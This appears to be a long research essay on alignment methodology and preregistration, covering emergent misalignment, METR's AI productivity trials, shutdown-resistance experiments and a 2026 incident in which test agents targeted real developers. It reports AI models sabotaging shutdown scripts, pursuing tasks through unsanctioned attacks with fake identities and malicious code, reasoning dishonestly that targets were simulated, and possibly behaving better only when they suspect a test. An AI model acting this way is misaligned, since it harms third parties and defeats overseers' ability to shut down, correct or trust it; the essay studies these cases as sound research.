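Later work has made emergent misalignment much easier to produce. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the best earlier open model. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

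The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn about villains and other unpleasant characters from human writing, and that narrow training on bad behavior makes them more likely to act like those characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after such training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Training on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

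*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar intervention during training. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions already in the model cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) then searched a million web documents for text associated with such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

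Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how similar each test question was to the training examples in the original model's representations. The fine-tuned model gave worse answers to questions that were more similar, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that had only been told to act evil did not show this pattern. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. These results are hard to explain if a single switch turns a model evil, but persona features could still contribute in many cases.

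Li and colleagues describe the effect as predictable before training. Their measure uses only the original model, but they reported the network layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after seeing the fine-tuned models' answers. Many other layers showed the same relationship, so the finding is probably sound, but it is still an explanation of known results. Publishing predictions for a new dataset before training on it would be a stricter test.

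Other researchers question how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length, which is a reason to be careful about the quick cure at OpenAI too. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports training models on odd but harmless preferences, such as unpopular tastes in art and music. About 5 percent of the coherent answers then counted as misaligned, roughly the rate others had reported after training on malicious code.

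The effect is well established for bad advice, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it by changing a model's internal features. They don't agree on why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still called the question contested in November 2026.

### Good news or bad news

Optimists and pessimists drew different lessons from emergent misalignment, but Yudkowsky, a pessimist, called it "possibly" the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if training a model on bad code makes it bad in other ways, then its good qualities must be connected too, and people might get more useful work out of AI before it becomes dangerous. He admitted that he would not have predicted the result.

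Yudkowsky did not think the result changed the eventual outcome. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares call it a positive but minor update in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They doubt that the model's idea of goodness is close enough to actual goodness for a superintelligence to pursue safely. They also think that having a concept of goodness is very different from being driven by it, since the same model can profess virtue after one round of training and vice after another.

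Maxwell Tabarrok drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same connection. If good and bad behaviors are strongly correlated, he argued, developers can train good behavior in specific situations and expect it to spread. Yo Shavit took the result as further evidence that the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, describes reality poorly. Kokotajlo answered that Shavit was attacking a stronger claim than the orthogonality thesis.

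Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the result bad news because he was already fairly optimistic. He thought there had long been good evidence that developers could make models helpful and harmless, so he learned little from the connection between good behaviors. He had not expected that a small amount of narrow training could have such broad and unintended effects.

Turner and Yudkowsky could both be reasoning correctly, because whether a result is good or bad news depends on what a person expected beforehand. But nobody had recorded what either of them expected. As with blackmail in staged tests, the opposite result would have had to support the opposite conclusion, so Yudkowsky should have been slightly more worried if the models had written bad code but otherwise behaved well. Asking him in advance how he would react to each result would have shown whether he accepted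 that.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best shared crux in the 2023 project was METR's possible verdict on self-replicating models. METR collected more precise forecasts for a randomized trial with 16 programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour to work on large, well-known software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

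Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. This order matters because a programmer who already knew the assignment might have chosen easier tasks for one condition. The 246 tasks took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

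METR also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result. It offered most of them up to $50, paying less for larger errors. The table shows how long people expected a task to take with AI if it would take 100 minutes without it, followed by METR's measurements from this study and a later one.

| | Minutes with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
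| Economists' forecast | 61 | – |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | – |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 | – |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | 80 | – |
| Measured, early 2025 | 119 | 102–139 |
| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | 82 | 62–109 |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | 96 | 85–109 |

In METR's study, everyone expected AI to save programmers time, but tasks took longer with it. The programmers were decent planners, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Even after using it, they estimated that it had saved them 20 percent of their time, and METR would have reported that saving if it had only asked them at the end.

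Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. They warned that the result might not hold for newer projects, less familiar code or later models.

### The 2026 revision

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now seemed to save the original group 18 percent of their time and the new group 4 percent. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

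Programmers' reluctance to work without AI made the time saving hard to measure. More of them declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished no tasks in the condition without AI. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than it measured, because the missing people and tasks are those for which AI helps most.

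*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis of the new data, estimated a 6 percent speedup overall and a 12 percent speedup on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that their forecasts had become more useful, at least for identifying where AI would help more.

In a survey published that May, METR (2026) found that people who use AI at work reported a median speedup of 3x. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged AI's effect in the first trial. Respondents also forecast that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. Testing that forecast would require another experiment, because a repeat survey would only show whether their opinions had changed.

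### What the forecasts could not show

METR's numbers, unlike the emergent misalignment survey, allow a comparison between groups of forecasters. The economists were off by 58 percentage points and the machine-learning experts by 57, so the trial gives almost no evidence about which group understands AI better.

Neither study grouped its forecasters by their views on the danger of AI. METR grouped them by profession, and Evans reported the reaction of AI safety researchers as a whole. METR could have asked the experts when they expected AI to automate AI research and checked whether those who expected it soon also predicted the largest time savings. That would have been a small test of a disagreement that matters a great deal to the optimists.

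The emergent misalignment survey could also have tested theories of what training produces by recording forecasts from supporters of each theory. If researchers who think a model's good qualities are closely connected had given the result a 30 percent chance, and those who think these qualities are separate habits had given it 5 percent, the result would have favored the first group's theory by a factor of 6, regardless of how either group explained it later.

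The two studies also didn't ask forecasters how each outcome would change their minds. Someone who expects AI research to accelerate soon could therefore dismiss the slowdown as specific to early-2025 tools, while someone who doesn't could dismiss the later speedup as unreliable. METR's own caveats would support either response. Arguments over other results, such as models resisting shutdown in tests, have the same problem.

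Researchers can use this kind of survey even for discoveries they did not plan. Betley and colleagues found their effect by accident, so they could not have registered a prediction about it. They could still ask people who had not heard about it to predict the result, and they could write a new set of test questions in advance.

### How common registration is

Pre-registration is still rare in alignment research. Nobody seems to have counted the examples, but few are known from 2025 and 2026. None of them appears to be a registered report, in which, before the results exist, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study.

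*Alignment Backfire* (2026), which tested safety instructions on groups of AI agents in 16 languages, registered three of its four studies and disclosed that the hypotheses of the fourth came afterward. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) registered a prediction that a model's internal activity would show a competitive motive more strongly than its answers did. The data did not support this, and a second registered hypothesis could not be tested properly. The paper lists several changes to the planned analysis, some made after a first look at the data. Because the original plan is public, readers can discount the paper's other findings accordingly.

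Registration is more established in studies of how people use AI, where the methods come from medicine and social science. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. This is a question about safety, not alignment. Of the 77 people with AI, 5.2 percent completed the registered sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the 76 who had only the internet. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI might make success about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also consistent with no benefit.

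Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI models need preregistration more than experiments on people do, because trying another prompt or model takes only seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether irrelevant numbers influence models' estimates. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong humanlike bias, no bias, or the opposite bias. A researcher could have published any one of these results, and even found three models that agreed on it.

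Vaccaro answers the objection that others can repeat such cheap experiments by arguing that shared code lets them repeat only the version the researcher chose to publish. The proposed template therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Researchers could lie about this, but honest disclosure would give readers a much better idea of how much to trust the result.

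Alignment researchers have been less enthusiastic. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considered a public registry linked to a journal that would publish negative results, but concluded that it was probably not worth creating. Experts would have to spend time checking whether failed projects had been carried out competently. Some results would also be too dangerous to publish, and a team that registered an experiment and then went silent might reveal that it had found something. The risk of revealing a dangerous result is a good reason to keep some plans confidential until the work is finished, but most experiments on how models behave do not carry that risk.

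*An alignment journal* describes a planned journal that would pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and publish a reviewer's summary beside each article. It would be a natural place to start publishing registered reports, but the listed features don't include them.

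## Competing explanations of the same model misbehaviour

When nobody records a forecast, the argument over a surprising result starts after everyone has seen it. This happened in 2025, when two groups of researchers disagreed about why some AI models interfered with their own shutdown. Together, the groups ran many of the experiments that opponents in an adversarial collaboration would have wanted, but they worked separately and never agreed on what each outcome would mean.

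### Models that interfered with a shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, gave models a series of simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when told to "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed that instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, even without it.

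Commenters on the first results objected that the models had received conflicting orders, because a model that allows the shutdown cannot finish its task. Palisade therefore wrote four clearer prompts. In the strongest, it wrote that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction." Clearer prompts reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's models still often sabotaged the shutdown. Codex-mini, a coding model, prevented it in 47 percent of runs with a prompt instructing the model to allow shutdown even if its task was incomplete.

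Palisade also looked for a survival motive. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" in the request to allow shutdown reduced resistance only in o3. Warning a model that it would "never run again" substantially increased resistance in every model tested. Schlatter and colleagues thought this warning was so unrealistic that the models probably recognized it as fiction, and that a model might be imitating characters who fight for their lives, so they did not conclude that the models wanted to survive.

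### Google DeepMind's instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment to find out why models had resisted shutdown in Palisade's first tests. Palisade published its clearer prompts while they were preparing their post. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version of the prompt.

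| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as noncompliance, including submitting answers early or looking through files. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. This difference probably explains why Gemini obeyed every time in Palisade's test but only 84 percent of the time in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's. However, the other 16 percent included some attempts to disable the shutdown script, which are more serious.

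OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3 percent, but this applies only to that prompt in that setting.

When Gemini disobeyed the advance warning, it always wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. In 89 percent of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared Gemini to an escape room player who finds the key and hears a voice say that taking it will end the game early. The player might well suspect that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

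Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts and confirmed that these worked less well than their own. A commenter on Palisade's post wrote another prompt, which described the task as a game. The model would earn points for doing what the user asked or, if a shutdown notice arrived, for shutting down instead. O3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini did so once. Adding a version of the "never run again" warning produced at most two failures in 100. The commenter had revised the prompt repeatedly while testing it on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the most convincing.

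### What each explanation predicted

The argument mixed up three explanations. A model might have a drive to preserve itself, it might pursue its task so strongly that it overrides instructions, or it might fail to identify which instruction takes priority. Nobody registered predictions, but each explanation implies a prediction about how the model would behave in the variants the researchers tried.

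| Variant | Wants to survive | Driven to finish | Unsure of priorities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown clearly comes first | Resists | Sometimes resists | Complies | Depended on the wording |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | Complied |
| Model will never run again | Resists more | No change | No change | Resisted more with Palisade's prompt, hardly at all with the others |

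The second variant is the best evidence against a strong survival drive, because a model that wanted to keep running would have just as much reason to resist after finishing its work. The third variant is compatible with a weak drive that clear instructions override, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge. They concluded that this setting is too sensitive to wording to measure such a drive, and that it shouldn't change anyone's view of self-preservation much.

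Only the first variant separates a drive to finish from confusion about priorities, and its evidence is mixed. "Priority over literally any other instruction" would not confuse a person, but if a model disobeys it, a defender of the confusion theory can say that the instruction was still unclear to the model. If every instruction a model disobeys counts as unclear, no result could refute the theory. The researchers could have avoided this by having people who did not know the results rate the clarity of each prompt.

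Palisade and Nanda have since agreed that the behavior came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade Research's fundraising appeal from December 2025, says that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. Much of the Google DeepMind study therefore tested a theory that Palisade had raised as a possibility but had not adopted. The test was still useful because many people who hear "shutdown resistance" assume the model is afraid to die.

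### What remained in dispute

The more important disagreement appeared in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. One critic argued that a model resisting shutdown to finish a task is a case of instrumental convergence, whether or not the model has a survival drive. Clear instructions can suppress one such behavior at a time, but the critic expected the same reasoning to reappear elsewhere and grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

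One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that a goal the user sets for one session is much less worrying than a goal that a model carries from one session to the next. The researcher argued that the worst long-term dangers become much easier to handle if developers can tell a model which constraints come first and have it obey, and called this a crux. The critic disagreed that it was a crux, because a model could rediscover the usefulness of power every time it received a new task.

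Commenters proposed two further tests. In one, the prompt would say only that the model's real goal was to obey the user's intent. Its proposer guessed that the model would still resist shutdown, and the person who replied agreed, because the model would not know what the user intended. In the other, developers would train a goal into the model and then test it with a shutdown that conflicted with that goal. Both sides expected resistance here too. Like the opponents at the 2025 workshop, they predicted the same results but disagreed about what they would mean.

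Later evidence has done little to change this. In February 2026, Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot and reported that explicit instructions reduced but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that some will do so even when the consequence is an existential catastrophe. It adds that most of Palisade's results with another twelve models could reasonably count as evidence against widespread resistance. The 2025 experiments were mostly about the first claim, which both research groups accept. Optimists and pessimists disagree about the third, and varying the wording of a math quiz provides little evidence about it.

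### An incident with real targets

In July 2026, a drive to complete tasks became the leading explanation for a more serious kind of misbehaviour, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents solve hacking challenges. The agents had open internet access, and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions.

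Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

According to UK AISI, the agents did this to solve the challenge. As in the shutdown experiments, unclear instructions may have contributed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents also attacked in some runs where they had everything needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the mistake cannot explain all the attacks.

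The rival explanation was that the model thought everyone it dealt with was part of a simulation. Both sides could cite the model's reasoning. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's view that GitHub, the site hosting the software project, was "genuinely real", but reports that the model seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told CTech that the model had acted with "apparent awareness that it was targeting a real person". His claim was too confident in August, when the institute still described the evidence as mixed.

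### Telling the model that the target was real

UK AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident independently and published their reports on the same day in October. UK AISI built simulated copies of the challenge, which let it change one detail at a time. In one version, it told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the model had attacked only because it believed its targets were simulated, this should have lowered the attack rate. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the rate did not fall.

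This counts against the simulation theory, which explains the model's conduct as an honest mistake about its surroundings. The evidence is weaker if the model did not believe what the institute told it, and in the replays its disbelief would have been correct, because the people really were simulated. If a defender of the theory thinks there was a 40 percent chance that the model would dismiss the statement as part of the test, the 1/q ceiling limits the likelihood ratio of an unchanged attack rate to at most 2.5 against the theory. If other evidence lowered that chance to 10 percent, the ratio could be as high as 10.

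The institute did collect some evidence of this kind. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This shows that the model could recognize the harm when asked, but does not prove that it considered the harm while working on the challenge, because a direct question may prompt it to consider harm it would otherwise have ignored.

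The two explanations may also be parts of a single explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated but gave invalid justifications. Anthropic had described similar behaviour in September after four other incidents. Its models had disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic called these problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". A model might therefore conclude that a target is fake because that conclusion lets it continue. The replay result fits this account well, but nobody had used the account to predict it beforehand.

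Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) did not use the simulation theory to excuse the company's model, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the two organizations disagreed about newer Claude models, which attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. This dispute matters more for the future than the question about Mythos 5, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

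Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model says it knows that nothing is real. This is sensible, because one model gave that reason while attacking a real person. But as with blackmail in staged tests, evaluators would also have to give some weight to good behavior, even if the model suspects a test.

### The comparison with talking apes

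Researchers at UK AISI itself had made some of the strongest criticisms of such demonstrations a year before the incident. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Stories such as that of Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, excited researchers at the time. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

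Summerfield and colleagues argue that the scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that implies the models have beliefs and intentions. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

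One explanation for models' behaviour in shutdown experiments is that their instructions conflict. A model told to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut down may waver between the two. It might waver in the same way if researchers told it to recommend one dessert and also mentioned that another was better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. On this view, the shutdown behaviour seems alarming mostly because of the menacing story around it.

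The shutdown results partly support them. When priorities were clear, telling Gemini that a newer model would replace it made no difference. But Palisade's "never run again" warning increased resistance without changing which instruction came first, which would be unexpected if the story were irrelevant. The dessert comparison also doesn't fully answer the worry about control, because people need to be able to rely on an order to shut down more than on a choice of dessert, even if a model handles both in the same way.

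Palisade has conceded part of the criticism. It says that behavioral research mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but not when or why it will. It now plans to vary prompts and environments systematically and to examine the internals of open-weight models. An existence proof can still refute a claim that something does not happen. UK AISI had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training to leave outsiders alone, and a single run showed that this was a mistake.

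The July incident is also a better answer to one objection than any staged test could be. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves offstage. The comparison is a fair reason not to infer a model's character from a role. But the maintainer was not part of a test, and accepting the malicious code would have been just as dangerous if the model had only been playing a part.

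UK AISI's later work looks more like what Summerfield and colleagues recommend. Besides the replays, the institute ran fully simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Comparing rates across models gives much better evidence than one alarming transcript, although the comparison still depends on how realistic the simulations are.

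### What agreement beforehand would have saved

In both disputes, researchers proposed rival hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish between them, which is the most difficult part of an adversarial collaboration. They also published enough detail for opponents to build on each other's work. Palisade released its code and transcripts, and Google DeepMind tested its opponents' prompts as well as its own.

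In the shutdown dispute, Palisade and Google DeepMind could probably have avoided a round of testing if they had agreed on the experiment beforehand. If each group had first written down its preferred explanation, they would have seen that neither was defending a strong survival drive. They could then have concentrated on whether models obey a clear order while a task is unfinished. Each group could have contributed one prompt and run both on the same models, with the same definition of resistance. Instead, readers had to compare Palisade's rates of sabotage with Google DeepMind's rates of immediate compliance, and Google DeepMind had to run an additional test to find out why the results differed.

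The dispute also lacked a stopping point. The number of possible prompts is unlimited, so someone who wants to show resistance can keep looking for a prompt that produces it, and someone who wants to explain it away can keep looking for one that stops it. Kahneman's protocol would have given each side one further experiment after the first results. The groups could also have agreed to report how many prompts they tried, as Vaccaro recommends.

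But agreement would not have resolved the argument about instrumental convergence, because the critic in the comments could accept every rate in Google DeepMind's table and be no less worried. To address that critic's worry, the test would have had to measure whether one general instruction prevents many different kinds of harmful shortcuts, including some that the instruction's author had not thought of.

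UK AISI and Anthropic could have registered predictions for the replays of the July incident, though not for the incident itself, which was an accident. Before telling Mythos 5 that its target was real, each could have stated how far the attack rate should fall if the simulation theory was right. They could still register predictions for the newer models. If training explains the improvement, attacks should remain rare in scenarios that the models do not recognize as tests, but if test awareness explains it, attacks should become more common there. The two organizations would first have to agree on how to tell that a model had not recognized a test, since a model may suspect one without saying so.

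## What a joint test of an alignment dispute would look like

UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better or just suspect more often that they are being tested, and the two sides could test that question together. Nobody seems to have run a joint test of any alignment dispute, although people have proposed joint projects on AI risk since at least 2022.

### Proposals so far

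*Adversarial collaborations on important topics*, a 2022 call for projects, named the level of risk from advanced AI as a suitable subject. It invited people with opposing views to clarify their disagreement, then either resolve it or find an observation that would. It also suggested adding forecasts on any "double cruxes" (cruxes that both sides share) and trying different group sizes and degrees of moderation. The Forecasting Research Institute carried out much of this plan in 2023, but in only one format, so nobody knows whether a different format would have brought the two groups closer together.

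*There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that a leading AI safety researcher and someone who considers the risk insubstantial write a joint text. The proposer, an outsider to the field, could not tell where exactly the experts disagreed, and worried that the two writers might act in bad faith or rely so heavily on thought experiments that nothing could settle the matter. One commenter doubted that anyone could find a suitable skeptic, because most skeptics had not engaged much with the arguments and would not care enough to start. Another pointed out that no single skeptic could speak for the rest.

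The 2023 project only partly resolves the doubt about finding skeptics, because the institute paid the ones who took part, and most were superforecasters, not public critics with a position to defend. A prominent critic may be harder to recruit. In autumn 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks the dangers of AI may be overstated, turned down a live debate because the format seemed confrontational, and wrote an open letter instead. Alexander (2026), who had proposed the debate, agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that such debates are bad for finding the truth.

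Other opponents still debate in person. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute exchange from that August between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at several AI companies and at UK AISI. They took turns stating beliefs, and each used the height of his hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Irving signaled strong disagreement when Yudkowsky said that current institutions could not align superintelligence. A joint project could use this method to find disagreements quickly, but it would then have to turn one of them into a prediction.

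A 2025 proposal calls for two well-known opponents to look for an experiment on which they predict different results. The suggested pair was Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who rejects the idea that AI poses an existential threat. A team acceptable to both would run the experiment, and the two would bet publicly on the result, agreeing in advance that the loser would concede. The proposer considered this somewhat urgent, because every result that arrives without recorded predictions gives experts another chance to explain why they were right all along. The plan is close to Kahneman's protocol, but Yudkowsky may be the wrong person for it. He doubts that lessons from today's models carry over to much smarter ones, so a result on a current model might not change his mind.

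The closest project running in 2026 is CRUX, though it studies whether AI can automate AI research, not alignment. Before starting the agents on the two unpublished papers, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators to predict what would happen. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance of a paper good enough for a weak acceptance. Nearly all of them wrongly expected the agents to run into errors they could not fix. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team says in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future.

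Funding may also be available for a joint test of what safety training does. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, one of CRUX's funders, invited proposals for research on why models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar situations, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. The joint test would fit that description.

### A dispute about safety training

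In this example, a model breaks fewer rules in tests after safety training. Optimists think the training removed most of the model's disposition to break them, while pessimists think it mainly taught the model to hide that disposition when it suspects a test. All the example's rates, probabilities and costs are hypothetical.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behavior in benchmarks. In an earlier study it describes, reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement after training against scheming might have come from awareness of the test.

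Suppose that before safety training, a model breaks an explicit rule in 8 percent of trials, for example by using a password it was told not to use. Both sides expect the rate after training to be 2 percent when the model recognizes that it is being tested. For trials where the model doesn't recognize the test, the pessimists predict 6 percent and the optimists predict 2 percent.

The team writes 1,000 scenarios, each in two versions. One version contains obvious signs of a test, such as a made-up company with an implausible name. The versions are otherwise identical, so nobody can later say that one set of tasks was more tempting. Researchers have already built a benchmark of paired tasks that lets them switch such signs on and off separately.

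A further check is to run the model from before safety training on both versions of the scenarios. If it breaks the rules equally often in each, the signs probably do not change how tempting the tasks are. The check is imperfect because a model's ability to recognize tests also changes during training. Bharadwaj and Kirk followed one open model through its training and found that at first it almost never mentioned being tested. It mentioned this much more often after learning from example answers, less often after learning from preferences between answers, and more often again after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The earlier model might therefore break the rules equally often in both versions because it does not notice the signs.

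### What the result could show

With 1,000 trials in each condition, the pessimists expect about 60 violations in unrecognized tests and 20 in recognized ones. The optimists expect about 20 in each. The two sides agree to treat the conditions as different if the violation rate is at least 2 percentage points higher in unrecognized tests.

If the optimists are right, a difference that large would appear by chance about once in 1,000 experiments. If the pessimists are right, chance would keep it from appearing about once in 100. With only 100 trials per condition, each error would happen about one time in five.

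These figures assume that the trials are independent, which is why the team needs so many scenarios. Suppose it ran 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the results of runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 trials would then provide only as much information as about 345 independent ones (1,000 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.1). The team could see a false difference up to 3 percent of the time and miss a real one 9 percent of the time.

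Doubts about the measure are a bigger problem. Suppose both sides think there is a 10 percent chance that the measure has a flaw that would reverse the answer, either by creating a false difference or hiding a real one. The chance of finding a difference is then about 90 percent if the pessimists are right and 10 percent if the optimists are, so the likelihood ratio is about 9, just below the 1/q ceiling of 10. Without any doubts about the measure, 60 violations in the 1,000 unrecognized tests would favor the pessimists by about 400 billion to one.

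The table shows how two people would change their probability that safety training mainly hides the disposition.

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 80% | 75 |
| After a difference | 32% | 97% | 65 |
| After no difference | 0.6% | 31% | 30 |

Neither result would be decisive. Raising the optimist to 95 percent would take a likelihood ratio of 361, and lowering the pessimist to 5 percent would take one of 76 in the other direction. If the studies' possible flaws were unrelated, three that all found a difference would have a combined ratio of 729, and two that found none would have a combined ratio of 81. The team should therefore plan for at least two or three studies with different methods rather than one very large study.

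A single study should bring these two people much closer together on the narrow question. By their own numbers, the optimist gives the study a 14 percent chance of finding a difference, and the pessimist gives it 74 percent. If we use a compromise between those chances, as the 2023 project did for its cruxes, the expected gap between their views falls from 75 points to about 44. The best shared question in that project was expected to narrow the gap by about one point, though that gap was about the much larger question of catastrophe.

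The effect on that larger question would be smaller here too. Suppose the pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 28 percent if safety training mainly hides bad dispositions and 13 percent if it removes them, for an overall estimate of 25 percent. Finding no difference would lower the overall estimate to about 18 percent, while finding one would raise it to just under 28.

### Choosing the people and the models

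Each side needs people who hold its view, have worked on the subject and can spend months on the project. Three per side would be safer than one, because the project could survive a withdrawal and would represent more than one version of each view. Prominent figures who don't want to take part could state in writing, before the results are known, whether they accept the design. Much of the argument over Cogitate came from researchers outside the two camps, who had never accepted its design.

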